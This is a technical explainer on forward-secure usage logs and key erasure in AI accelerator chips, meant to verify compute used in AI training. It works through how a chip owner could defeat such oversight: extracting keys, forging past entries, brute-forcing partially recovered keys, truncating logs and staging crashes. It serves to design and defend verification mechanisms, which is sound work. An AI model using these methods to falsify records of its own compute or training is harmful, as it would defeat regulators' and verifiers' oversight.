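# Forward-secure log keys and their erasure in AI accelerator chips

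## Usage logs in AI chips and the keys that protect them

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). A usage log is a record that such a chip would keep of its own work: how many operations it performed, in which hours, and perhaps whether the work looked like training a model or running a finished one. The chip would use a secret key to compute a short value, called a tag, for each entry, so that a remote reader could tell genuine entries from forged ones. The log is only as trustworthy as the key, and most of the difficulty lies in protecting the key, replacing it and erasing the old one.

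### Why a chip would record its own work

Several governments have tied rules on AI to the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of non-whole numbers). A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Neither included a way to check the figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

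A log on the chip would give the checker stronger evidence than the developer's word. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that issue signed measurements of their own activity. The simplest measurement is a count of operations or clock cycles. A more advanced chip would also distinguish AI work from other work, or confirm that a training dataset contained nothing from a forbidden category without revealing the data.

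Compute accounting is a kind of bookkeeping that turns usage counts into evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders check the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for NVIDIA's H100, reach the EU's threshold in 29 days, so one missing month of records is enough to hide a run of that size.

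Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI and found that four include on-chip verification mechanisms and five include reporting of compute use. The verifier reading the log could therefore be a domestic regulator, an outside auditor or a rival state. It could also be the chip's maker. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and trained AI on them in breach of NVIDIA's terms.

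An owner may want to alter the record because it is used to check compliance with rules and agreements. A company over a regulatory threshold faces risk assessments and reporting duties that a competitor just under it avoids. A state that has promised to limit training may suspect that the other side is cheating and want to keep pace secretly. Owners could also tamper with the record by deleting parts of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips sign certificates of which code and data produced a given model, and it addresses the risk that an owner would delete incriminating certificates. Its remedies include storing a running count of certificates that can only go up, and making chips slow down unless the verifier confirms receipt.

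A logging chip would have to protect its secrets for perhaps three years from the company that bought it, houses it and supplies its electricity, whereas a bank card protects its secrets from thieves.

### How far logging had got by December 2026

According to Ansari, the H100 already has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But engineers added them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. Governance requires a *secure meter*, a counter that the user can neither change nor reset, and a trusted path from the meter to the part of the chip that makes the tags.

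Researchers have proposed several designs. One, which Ansari reports from earlier work by James Petrie, spreads small security blocks across the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and counts down a usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up to 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists the accelerator's memory, instructions, performance counters and power use as information this processor could draw on. The cheapest option is to adapt the existing counters, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner because firmware can access them.

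None of these designs is close to a product. The FlexHEG overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), lists frameworks to "accurately verify and log the operations" of accelerators as research still to be done. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough chips in the field would have it. The step-by-step protocol in Baker and colleagues' appendix is probably the nearest thing to a specification, but it does not solve the hard problem of recognising a model or dataset that the owner has disguised.

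NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service superficially resembles an on-chip usage log. It installs a program on the host server, the ordinary computer that the GPUs plug into, and the program streams utilisation, temperature, errors and similar data to a cloud dashboard. In December 2025 NVIDIA described the service as opt-in and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (firms that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US to use the service, and put its coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. The stated purpose is to confirm the identity and location of chips for export-control audits. The signing that NVIDIA describes covers measurements that show the GPU is authentic and its configuration has not been tampered with, not the usage figures. Those figures pass through the host, and nothing in the description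 would stop someone who controls the host from changing them.

The House committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying "whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). This requirement concerns a chip's location, so a chip can meet it without recording its operations. In November, the bill was one of three on chip security under consideration for the Senate's annual defence act (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

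Usage can also be monitored from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current sensor around a GPU's supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A statistical model fitted only to data from permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training, even under five attempts to disguise the training. That is a strong result for a method that needs no secret inside the chip. But an outside sensor has to infer the work from indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues judge that on-chip mechanisms offer the clearest view of the computation but have the worst security problems. A large share of those problems involves keys.

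### Five terms from cryptography

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its output or to find two inputs with the same output. Changing a log entry therefore changes its hash, but anyone can compute a hash, so the hash alone does not prove who wrote the entry.

With a *message authentication code* (MAC), the chip computes a tag from a secret key and the log entry, and only a holder of the key can produce the right tag. The verifier checks the entry by recomputing the tag and comparing the two. This requires the same key, so the verifier could also forge entries.

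A *digital signature* avoids that by using two keys, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can only check them. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, the chip generates both keys, keeps the private key inside and sends the public key to a registry.

*Key derivation* computes new keys from an existing secret, usually by putting the secret and a label such as "log key" through a hash function or a MAC. Anyone who learns the secret can recompute all the derived keys, but a derived key gives no practical help in finding the secret.

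A *random number generator* produces unpredictable bits, which on a chip usually come from sampling electrical noise. A key made from these bits is secure only if they are hard to guess, because an attacker who can narrow the possible keys to a million can try them all on a laptop in about a second.

### Where a chip can keep a key

The two most important properties of each kind of storage here are whether the key survives when the power goes off and whether the chip can overwrite it.

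| Place | Survives power loss? | Can the chip rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop registers | No | Yes, in one clock cycle |
| SRAM | No | Yes, in a few clock cycles |
| Fuses | Yes | Only from 0 to 1, never back |
| Off-chip flash | Yes, for years | Yes, slowly and a limited number of times |
| Battery-backed memory | Yes, while the battery lasts | Yes |

A flip-flop is a small circuit that holds one bit, and a register is a row of flip-flops, so a 256-bit key needs 256 of them. Static random-access memory (SRAM) packs bits more tightly, typically using six transistors for each. It arranges them in a grid that the chip reads and writes one row at a time. Both registers and SRAM need constant power to hold their contents.

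Fuses are one-time-programmable cells, so they suit values that should never change. Chipmakers commonly use them for the *root secret*, the permanent device secret from which a chip derives its other keys. Fuses can also store a count that grows slowly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each increment, which works for counting licence activations but not arithmetic operations, because there are far too many of them.

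Flash memory keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten, but on an AI accelerator's circuit board it is a separate chip, so an owner can read it, copy it, and later restore the old copy. Encryption prevents the owner from reading the contents but not from restoring an old copy, and the encryption key must also be stored somewhere. Flash is also slow to write and wears out. For a counter that changes quickly, O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose keeping the working value in SRAM and backing it up to flash at intervals such as once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last copy when the power fails.

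Battery-backed memory is usually a small block of SRAM or registers with its own power supply. It keeps its contents through an outage, accepts a new key at any time, and lets a tamper sensor wipe the key while the rest of the machine is off. The drawback is that someone has to install, protect and eventually replace a battery in every server.

Designers would ideally put flash on the same piece of silicon as the logic. Microcontrollers and smart cards have had this *embedded flash* for decades, but leading-edge processors usually lack it. Flash stores a bit as electric charge on an isolated layer inside a transistor. Moving the charge takes roughly ten volts, and the insulation has to be thick enough to hold it there for years. The logic transistors in an AI accelerator run below one volt and have much thinner insulation, so ten volts would destroy them. To include both, a manufacturer would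 have to add high-voltage transistors and flash cells to the most expensive production process in the industry. That would require extra masks (the stencils that pattern each layer) and extra steps, all for a few kilobytes that a cheap separate chip can supply. Commercial embedded flash largely stopped at the 28-nanometre generation, several generations behind the H100. Foundries offer magnetic and resistive memories as successors, mainly for microcontrollers on older processes.

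So the accelerator has rewritable storage that loses its contents when the power fails, permanent storage that it cannot rewrite, and a flash chip that the owner can physically tamper with.

### A year under one key

Suppose a chip begins logging on 1 January with a single fixed MAC key. Every hour it records the time and the number of operations, computes a tag for the entry, and sends the entry and tag to the host, which stores them on an ordinary disk. The verifier, who has the same key, will collect the year's log on 31 December. Throughout January the owner uses the chip in an undeclared training run, and the log gains 744 entries of about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations each.

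In December the owner's engineers extract the key. The moment when an adversary learns the secrets then in the chip is called the *compromise*. Such an event is plausible. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's trusted-hardware features in 2024. Scher and Thiergart treat extraction of the private key as the main security issue for chips that report their location.

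The engineers now change the 744 January entries to show an idle chip and compute 744 new tags, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. When the verifier recomputes the tags, they all match, because a tag does not record when it was computed. Digital signatures would also have failed, since the stolen private key can sign entries for January as well as December. Including each entry's hash in the next entry would have helped only if the verifier already held a later hash from the chain. Otherwise, the forger could recompute the chain from January onward.

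Two things limit the damage. If the verifier had collected the log every month, January's entries would have been out of the engineers' reach by February, although frequent collection is awkward because some developers want to keep their clusters disconnected from outside networks. Extracting one chip's key also lets the owner hide only that chip's work, so concealing a run on ten thousand chips requires an extraction method that is cheap to repeat, or chips that share a key. Neither limit fixes the underlying flaw, which is that the chip still holds in December the key it used in January. If the chip had changed its key every day and destroyed the old one, the engineers could not have used anything in it to make a January tag. Cryptographers call this property forward security.

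## What forward security promises and what it assumes

In a forward-secure log, each key protects one *epoch*, which is a stretch of time or a number of log entries. At the end of each epoch, the chip computes the next key from the current one with a function that nobody can run backwards, then destroys the old key. This process is called *key evolution*.

In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit a 1997 technical report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with the first definition of forward security for logs, under the name *forward integrity*. Two months later, Schneier and Kelsey published a complete logging protocol in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The typical case in this literature is a machine that can be trusted until an intruder takes it over. An AI chip, however, is in the hands of an owner who may want to falsify its log throughout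 its working life, so it matters exactly what forward security promises.

### The forgery game

Cryptographers define the property as a game between a challenger, who runs the logging scheme, and an adversary with realistic computing power. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, use a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. The challenger picks a random starting key and keeps it secret.
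2. The adversary submits log entries of their choice and receives a valid tag for each. Whenever they like, they ask the challenger to move to the next epoch, and the challenger evolves the key.
3. In some epoch b, again of their choice, the adversary breaks in and receives the key for epoch b.
4. The adversary names an epoch, an entry and a tag. They win if the epoch is earlier than b, the tag is valid for it, and the challenger never tagged that entry in that epoch.

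A scheme has forward integrity if every such adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. Step 2 suits AI chips because the owner decides what the chip runs and so strongly influences what its log contains. Forward integrity does not protect epoch b, because anyone with that epoch's key can tag any entry they like in it. Shorter epochs therefore leave less of the log exposed.

Forward *secrecy* is a different property, which keeps old messages unreadable after a key leaks. An eavesdropper may have stored encrypted messages for years, so a leaked encryption key can do harm at any later date. A leaked tag key, however, is useful to a forger only until the verifier has received the log for that key's epoch.

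*Post-compromise security* restores protection for future entries after a break-in. *Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for hiding personal data in Android logs, lists it as a separate design goal from forward secrecy. Key evolution alone cannot provide it, because an adversary with the current key can compute every later key just as the chip does. Recovery requires a fresh secret that the adversary does not see. Ma and Tsudik mention that a remote trusted server or a trusted hardware component in the machine could supply it.

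### A chain of MAC keys

The simplest forward-secure log uses HMAC, a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The chip and the verifier share a random 256-bit key K₀ before the owner receives the chip. Epoch 0 contains only an opening entry. In each epoch i, the chip then does the following:

1. It computes a tag key, Tᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, "tag").
2. It tags each entry by applying HMAC, under Tᵢ, to the epoch number, the entry's position and the entry itself.
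3. At the end of the epoch, it computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(Kᵢ, "evolve").
4. It overwrites Kᵢ with Kᵢ₊₁, and erases Tᵢ.

The verifier still has K₀, so they can compute the same keys and check every tag without ever having contacted the chip in between.

The separate tag key keeps an entry's tag from exposing the next key. If the chip applied HMAC to entries directly under Kᵢ, an owner who got the single word "evolve" into the log would receive HMAC(Kᵢ, "evolve"), the next key, as its tag.

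Suppose the log runs for eight epochs and the owner extracts K₅ during epoch 5. They can compute K₆, K₇ and K₈ from K₅, so they can forge epochs 5 to 8. Epochs 1 to 4 are safe because getting K₄ would mean running HMAC backwards or guessing 256 bits. But if the memory cells that once held K₃ still contain a readable trace of it, the owner can evolve K₃ into K₄, derive both tag keys, and forge epochs 3 and 4 as well.

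| What the adversary has | Epochs open to forgery | Epochs still protected |
|---|---|---|
| K₅ | 5–8 | 1–4 |
| K₅ and a trace of T₃ | 3 and 5–8 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| K₅ and a trace of K₃ | 3–8 | 1 and 2 |
| K₅ and a trace of K₀ | 1–8 | None |

The oldest chain key that leaves a recoverable trace determines how far back an owner can forge log entries, however well the chip erased the later keys. A partial trace can be enough. An owner who recovers 216 of K₃'s 256 bits can try all 2⁴⁰ values of the remaining 40, evolve each candidate twice and compare the result with K₅. At a billion HMACs a second, the search takes at most 37 minutes.

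Even a perfect chip must briefly hold two keys at once, because it needs Kᵢ to compute Kᵢ₊₁. With the common SHA-256 hash, HMAC on a short message takes four runs of a 64-round function. A circuit that performs one round per clock cycle needs at least 256 cycles, or about a quarter of a microsecond at one gigahertz. At the end, the new key is in the hash circuit's output while the old one is still in the key register. Schneier and Kelsey note in a footnote that an attacker who takes control before the update learns the old key and can alter the entry it protects.

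Erasing the old key first would avoid the overlap, but a crash before the new key is stored would leave the machine with neither. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) point out in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* that an operating system may reorder the two steps, which can lead to the same loss.

### Where the proof assumes perfect erasure

The security proof assumes that HMAC is a *pseudorandom function*, meaning that its outputs on different inputs look like independent random strings to anyone without the key. K₀ is random and the adversary has never seen it, so the challenger can replace T₀ and K₁ with fresh random strings. This changes the adversary's chance of winning by at most ε, the small advantage anyone has in telling HMAC from a truly random function. K₁ is now random and unseen too, so the challenger can do the same with T₁ and K₂, and so on up to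 the break-in.

After b replacements, the key that the adversary receives is unrelated to any earlier tag key. To win, they must forge a tag under a random key they have never seen, which is ordinary MAC forgery. If the chance of that is at most δ for each key, the adversary's total chance is at most b(ε + δ). With hourly epochs over three years, b is 26,280, a little under 2¹⁵. If ε + δ is 2⁻¹²⁸, the total chance is still below 2⁻¹¹³.

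The definition assumes erasure at step 3 of the game, where the adversary receives the key for epoch b *and nothing else*. The proof assumes it in the word "unseen". If the adversary also has a trace of K₃, the proof can no longer replace K₄ with a random string, because the adversary can evolve the trace and notice the difference. A stronger hash function would not help, because the verifier has to be able to compute K₄ from K₃, and anyone else who has K₃ can do the same.

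The designers of these schemes acknowledge that they depend on secure erasure. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can irretrievably delete information from its short-term memory. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a fast logger for Linux, and assumes that "if a variable is overwritten, one cannot recover the old value". Dörre and Ottenhues say that secure erasure is a research topic of its own and not easy to achieve. The assumption is mostly reasonable for a program on a server that intruders attack over the network. It is much harder to meet when the chip's owner can examine the bare chip in a laboratory.

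Proofs can also be wrong. *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (Hartung, 2017) broke three schemes that had published security proofs, and found the flaws in the proofs. A proof can also be correct for a model that leaves out part of the real system. Dörre and Ottenhues studied journald, the logging service in many Linux distributions, which evolves its keys by the clock. They found three vulnerabilities, one of which let an intruder forge arbitrary entries for any past time without triggering a warning from the checking tool. Their corrected scheme rejects an entry if its timestamp falls outside the epoch whose key tagged it. The same check matters for a chip, because without it an owner with K₅ could write an entry dated to epoch 2 and tag it as part of epoch 5.

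### The Schneier–Kelsey log

In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, an untrusted machine keeps the log and a trusted machine holds the first key. The key evolves after every entry, so each entry is its own epoch. For each entry, the untrusted machine encrypts the data and computes a hash over the encrypted data, the entry's type and the previous entry's hash. It tags this hash with the current key, then overwrites the key with its hash. Since each entry's hash depends on the one before, nobody can swap or remove an entry without detection.

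Each entry's encryption key comes from that entry's authentication key and type. The trusted machine can therefore give an auditor the keys to read some types of entry without letting them change any. An AI company might be more willing to accept an auditor who can read operation counts but not the names of its models.

To start a log, the untrusted machine sends the first key to the trusted one, encrypted and signed, and records the exchange as the first entry. An intruder who later deletes the whole file cannot pretend that no log existed. If the trusted machine's reply does not arrive in time, the untrusted machine writes an entry recording the abnormal closure, so an intruder cannot explain a missing file by claiming that the connection failed. To close the log, the untrusted machine writes a final entry and deletes the last key, so an intruder who arrives later has no key with which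 to add entries.

Schneier and Kelsey note that once an intruder controls the machine, it will write whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography also cannot stop anyone from deleting entries, and can only make the deletion visible when the log reaches the trusted machine. If a fast and reliable connection to that machine were always available, the untrusted machine could send each entry as it occurred, and the scheme would be unnecessary. The scheme is useful in cases such as AI clusters that their operators keep off outside networks.

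### Deleting the end of the log

Suppose the owner breaks in during epoch 5 and deletes everything from epochs 3 and 4. The entries for epochs 1 and 2 still have valid tags, and nothing in those tags shows that more entries once followed. Ma and Tsudik call this a *truncation attack*, and argue that both the Schneier–Kelsey log and Bellare and Yee's are vulnerable to it until the log is closed, because the verifier does not know how long the log should be.

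As a partial remedy, Bellare and Yee's design closes every epoch with an entry that states how many entries the epoch contained. An owner with K₅ cannot forge the closing entries for epochs 3 and 4. If epochs follow the calendar, the verifier knows how many closing entries to expect and sees that two are missing. If an epoch instead lasts for a fixed number of entries, the owner can claim that the chip was idle and never logged enough entries to close those epochs. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate is wasteful on most systems, where events come unevenly. A usage meter that reports every hour anyway does not have this problem, so an AI chip should probably use calendar epochs and close each one even when it did no work.

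Their own remedy is an *aggregate tag*. The machine keeps a single running value, which it updates for each new entry by hashing the old value together with the entry's tag. It then erases the tag and the old value. To cut the log back to the end of epoch 2, the owner would need the running value from that moment, which has been erased.

The chip must also erase old running tags, and erasing them doesn't protect the log if a copy exists elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues note that an intruder who finds old tags in readable form can delete the recent entries and put an old tag back, so Nitro encrypts the running tags that it saves to storage. The danger is greater for an AI chip because the owner controls the log's disk from the start and can copy every value that leaves the chip. The running tag must therefore either stay inside the chip or leave it encrypted.

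The attack works on real software. According to Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, an attacker can truncate a log sealed by journald and then resume sealing, and the integrity check will show no error. The vendor reportedly denied that this was a vulnerability.

Checking too few tags can also create a weakness. Ma and Tsudik describe an intruder who changes old entries in the Schneier–Kelsey log, recomputes the hashes, and uses the stolen key to make a valid tag for the newest entry. A reader who asks for only the newest tag to be checked will accept the altered log. Checking every tag exposes the change, because the tags on the altered entries no longer match.

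When closing entries reveal a gap, someone still has to decide what it means. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, missing epochs could count as unexplained chip-hours, which would make deleting them as suspicious as the run the deletion was meant to hide. The owner would then want an innocent explanation for the gap.

### Blaming a crash

When a computer crashes, it loses whatever it had not yet written to disk, often including the newest log entries and sometimes the current key. In 2017 Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir showed that an intruder could exploit this by truncating the log, deleting the keys and crashing the machine, so that the loss looks accidental. According to Avizheh and colleagues, this *crash attack* worked against every secure logging scheme that existed at the time.

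Blass and Noubir's scheme, SLiC, encrypts each entry and puts it at a pseudorandom position in the log file, moving an existing entry to make room. An intruder who sees the file once cannot tell which entries are recent, and so does not know which to delete.

Avizheh and colleagues defeated SLiC with an adversary who watches the file from the beginning. This adversary copies the file after an early entry, then later breaks in, puts the old copy back, wipes the keys and crashes the machine. The old copy is a valid file, so the shuffling does not help. An owner who stores the chip's log on their own disk could make such copies every hour.

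Their defense uses two keys, one that changes with every entry and a slower one that changes at unpredictable moments, on average once in m entries, and tags the entry at which it changes. Both are in a small protected memory that the adversary can read only after breaking in. After a crash, the verifier checks whether the slower key matches the length of the log. If that key changed within the stretch the owner deleted, its current value does not match the shortened log, and the earlier value has been erased. Wiping the slower key does not help, because a genuine crash rarely destroys it and the verifier treats its absence as tampering.

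Suppose a crash can destroy at most c entries, and the owner deletes r entries beyond those. Avizheh and colleagues bound the owner's chance of success by

(1 − 1/m)ʳ × 1/(⌊c/m⌋ + 1),

where ⌊c/m⌋ is c/m rounded down. The first factor is the chance that the slower key never changed during those r entries. Take a chip that writes one entry an hour, loses at most two in a crash, and changes its slower key once a day on average, so that m = 24. An owner who tries to remove 744 further entries, a whole January, has a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁴. An owner who removes 24 has a chance of 36%. The method is good at protecting months and poor at protecting days.

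A smaller m would catch shorter deletions, but the slower key would change more often, so a genuine crash would be more likely to destroy it. Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates. The keys must survive a crash, so the protected memory must be non-volatile, but leading-edge accelerators usually have no rewritable non-volatile memory on the chip. The scheme also depends on erasure, because an owner who recovers an old value of the slower key can roll the log back to when that value was current.

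*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) instead describes a scheme that makes lost entries recoverable. The scheme mixes each entry into a few cells of a table, for instance five, at positions that depend on an evolving key. It can rebuild about √n lost entries out of n, with a table only 12% larger than the plain log. For three years of hourly entries, that is about 162 entries, or nearly a week. It treats altered cells as lost, so it can also reverse small-scale tampering, but it cannot recover the log if the owner destroys the whole table.

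### A verifier who can forge

Whoever holds K₀ can compute every key in the chain and forge any entry in any epoch. The chip destroys K₀ at the end of epoch 0, but the verifier has to keep it for as long as the log runs. Key evolution therefore gives no protection against a dishonest verifier, or against a thief who breaks into the verifier's computer. A disputed log also proves little to a third party. If a government holding K₀ accuses a company of an undeclared training run, the company can reply that the government wrote the entries itself.

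Ma and Tsudik reduce the problem by running two chains with different starting keys. An auditor receives one starting key and a trusted server keeps the other. The auditor can forge tags on their own chain, but the altered log will then not match the server's tags. Two rival states could do the same with one chain each, so that neither could alter the log without creating a mismatch with the other's tags.

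Schneier and Kelsey suggest another way to limit what the checking machine knows. The logging machine announces in advance how many entries the log will have. The checking machine uses the log's first key to compute the final authentication key and the keys needed to read the entries, then deletes that first key. A thief who later breaks into the checking machine can read the log and forge its last entry, but cannot alter the others. The checking machine must now also erase a key reliably. Signatures, as used in *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005), are a more thorough solution because the verifier holds only a public key.

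### An owner who has the chip from the first day

The owner of an AI chip is a less familiar adversary than the network intruder, but earlier work has considered similar cases. Schneier and Kelsey considered devices whose owner does not own the secrets inside, such as electronic wallets that report to a bank. *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme* (van der Veeken, 2018) covers military devices that a trusted party prepares in a secure place, leaves in hostile territory without contact, and eventually collects.

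All of these designs assume that the initial setup can be trusted. Van der Veeken has a trusted party share the keys before deployment, and Ma and Tsudik assume that nobody has compromised the machine when the log starts. Goutam and colleagues trust the initial supply of keys and exclude physical attacks. For an AI chip, this means that K₀ has to be in place before the owner gets the chip, and that the chip must have no way to compute K₀ again, for instance from a permanent root secret in its fuses.

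The owner can try to break in at any time after delivery. Let b be the first epoch in which they succeed. Assuming perfect erasure, forward security protects epochs 1 to b − 1, but none from b onwards. If the owner succeeds in epoch 1, it protects no usage entries, and the log is worthless even though the security proof is still correct. The adversary wins the game in the proof only by forging an epoch before the break-in, and there is none worth forging.

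The owner can no longer change entries that the verifier has collected, so key evolution adds protection only for epochs completed between the last collection and the break-in. If the last collection was at the end of epoch a and the break-in was during epoch b, those are epochs a + 1 to b − 1. For example, with a collection after epoch 2 and a break-in during epoch 5, they are epochs 3 and 4. If the verifier collects after every epoch, key evolution adds nothing. Collected entries can still be false. If the break-in was in epoch 5 and the collection after epoch 6, the entries for epochs 5 and 6 may have been forged before the verifier received them.

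So forward security is strong against an owner who trains first and looks for a way to hide it later, like the one who ran an undeclared job in January and extracted the key in December. It gives little protection if the owner extracts the key before starting the secret run, because the owner can then write false entries as the run goes along and has no past entries to rewrite.

Forward security also protects newly installed chips less as extraction methods mature. If an owner needs 14 months to develop a method, the chips they bought at the start have up to 14 months of protected epochs. A chip of the same design installed in the fifteenth month may have almost none. A verifier should therefore trust the early record of an old chip more than any record from a new chip whose design has been on the market for years.

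A tamper sensor can create a protected record just before a break-in. Schneier and Kelsey expect real systems to log attempts to breach the tamper resistance, and a successful attacker will want to remove those entries. The attacker can do so if the key that tagged them is still in the chip, as it often will be with hourly epochs, whereas a chip that evolves its key after every entry will have already replaced it. Nitro similarly updates its key immediately after each log message because an intruder's first steps appear in the log shortly before the intruder gains full control. Dörre and Ottenhues note that journald cannot protect events just before a compromise, because it seals by time. An AI chip could keep hourly epochs for ordinary entries and evolve its key immediately whenever a sensor fires.

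If no sensor fires, the verifier does not know b. Schneier and Kelsey concede that after an unlogged attack, no one can be certain that the machine was still uncompromised at a given date. They add that an attacker could log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that the entries forged in between appear to predate the compromise. Even if every tag is valid, the log therefore shows only that the entries before the first compromise are genuine, without showing when it happened. Evidence about the date has to come from outside the cryptography, and Schneier and Kelsey suggest combining their scheme with tamper resistance and regular physical inspection.

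They also describe a way for devices to protect one another's logs. Two machines exchange the latest hashes of their logs, and each enters the other's hash in its own log. In a cluster of AI chips, an owner who wanted to rewrite epoch 3 on one chip would then have to change the matching entries on its neighbours, which requires their epoch 3 keys too. This would help even where erasure is imperfect, since recovering K₃ from a single chip would no longer be enough. But the owner has all the chips in the same building, and a method that recovers an old key from one chip may well work on the rest.

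## Erasing a key held in a register or SRAM

At the end of each epoch in the HMAC chain, the chip overwrites Kᵢ with Kᵢ₊₁ and erases Tᵢ. By then the old key has passed through a hash circuit, probably a bus, and perhaps a processor, and any of these may still hold a copy. Engineers also use "delete" for several operations, one of which leaves the key in place.

### Four operations called deletion

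*Releasing* a memory location marks it as free, but the old bits remain until something else happens to overwrite them.

*Overwriting* a key stores a new value in the cells that held it, so no ordinary read of those cells returns the key. It does not erase copies of the key stored elsewhere.

*Cryptographic erase* applies to data that is already encrypted. The device leaves the ciphertext in place but destroys the encryption key, so the data can no longer be read.

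*Physical erasure* makes the value unrecoverable by any measurement the adversary can perform on the silicon. A correct overwrite does not guarantee this. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) measured how an earlier customer's data had aged the transistors in a cloud FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user configures), and recovered the data even though the customer had removed it.

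Forward security requires physically erasing every expired chain key and tag key, because its definition assumes the adversary obtains only the current key. Releasing a register or SRAM location does not help erase the key it holds, but overwriting erases the key if it reaches every copy and the cells keep no trace of the old value.

Cryptographic erase is useful when a copy of a key has to leave the chip. Suppose the chip backs up K₃ to flash so that the log can continue after a power cut. It can encrypt the backup with a wrapping key held in battery-backed memory, then overwrite the wrapping key when epoch 3 ends. Even if the owner has copied the flash fifty times, this makes the backup and all its copies unreadable. The chip still has to erase the wrapping key physically, but that is one value to erase instead of fifty-one.

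### What stays in memory that nobody wipes

A cloud accelerator that releases memory without overwriting it can leave a user's data there after logout. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of AMD's Alveo U280, a data-centre accelerator card built around an FPGA. The card has its own DRAM, which stores bits as electric charge that leaks away unless it is constantly refreshed. On this card, the refresh circuit is part of the configuration loaded into the FPGA, so it disappears at logout and the data begins to decay.

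The team wrote 4 GB of data, logged out, and logged in again, as the next customer could. The cloud took 17 to 18 minutes to provide the card, and 86% of the bits were still correct. Fewer than 1% of the 32-bit words were fully intact, but a photograph stored in the memory was still recognisable. If several customers share a card, it keeps refreshing its memory for the others after one leaves, so the next customer can read everything the departing customer left behind.

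A key, unlike a photograph, must be recovered exactly to be useful. If 14% of the bits in a 256-bit key are wrong, an attacker who does not know which 36 or so have flipped faces around 2¹⁴⁶ combinations. However, Zhang and colleagues found that about 95% of the addresses that kept their data were the same from one trial to the next, and an attacker can map them in advance. With a perfect map, the attacker would only have to try values for the 36 uncertain bits, which takes about a minute at a billion guesses a second.

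The decay times do not apply to registers and SRAM inside a chip, which store bits differently, but the reason the data remained does. Clearing the FPGA's configuration did not clear the memory attached to it, and AMD's standard runtime software left that to the user. Amazon's F1 cloud service cleared the memory explicitly, so the omission was a choice rather than a hardware limit.

GPUs have had the same fault. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2014 and 2017 in which researchers recovered parts of web pages and other images from GPU memory after the user had logged out, because the software often allocated memory without initialising it. They also cite a 2023 report that new processes on Arm's Mali GPUs could read pages that terminated processes had freed. The first two findings are older than the H100 and the third concerns a mobile design, so none is evidence about how a current data-centre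 GPU behaves. They are still a good reason to keep log keys out of an accelerator's main memory.

### What the standards require

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, meaning chips or programs that handle keys. Its term for overwriting secrets is *zeroization*. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up*, an article by a company that works on open-source security chips, summarises the requirements. A module must:

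- overwrite its secrets with zeros, ones or random data;
- treat the zeroized values as inaccessible from then on;
- erase checksums and other integrity values computed from the secrets;
- indicate to the user that zeroization is complete.

The rule on checksums matters because a checksum contains information about the key. If a simple 32-bit checksum of K₃ survives, an owner needs only 184 of the key's bits, instead of 216, to find the rest in about 37 minutes.

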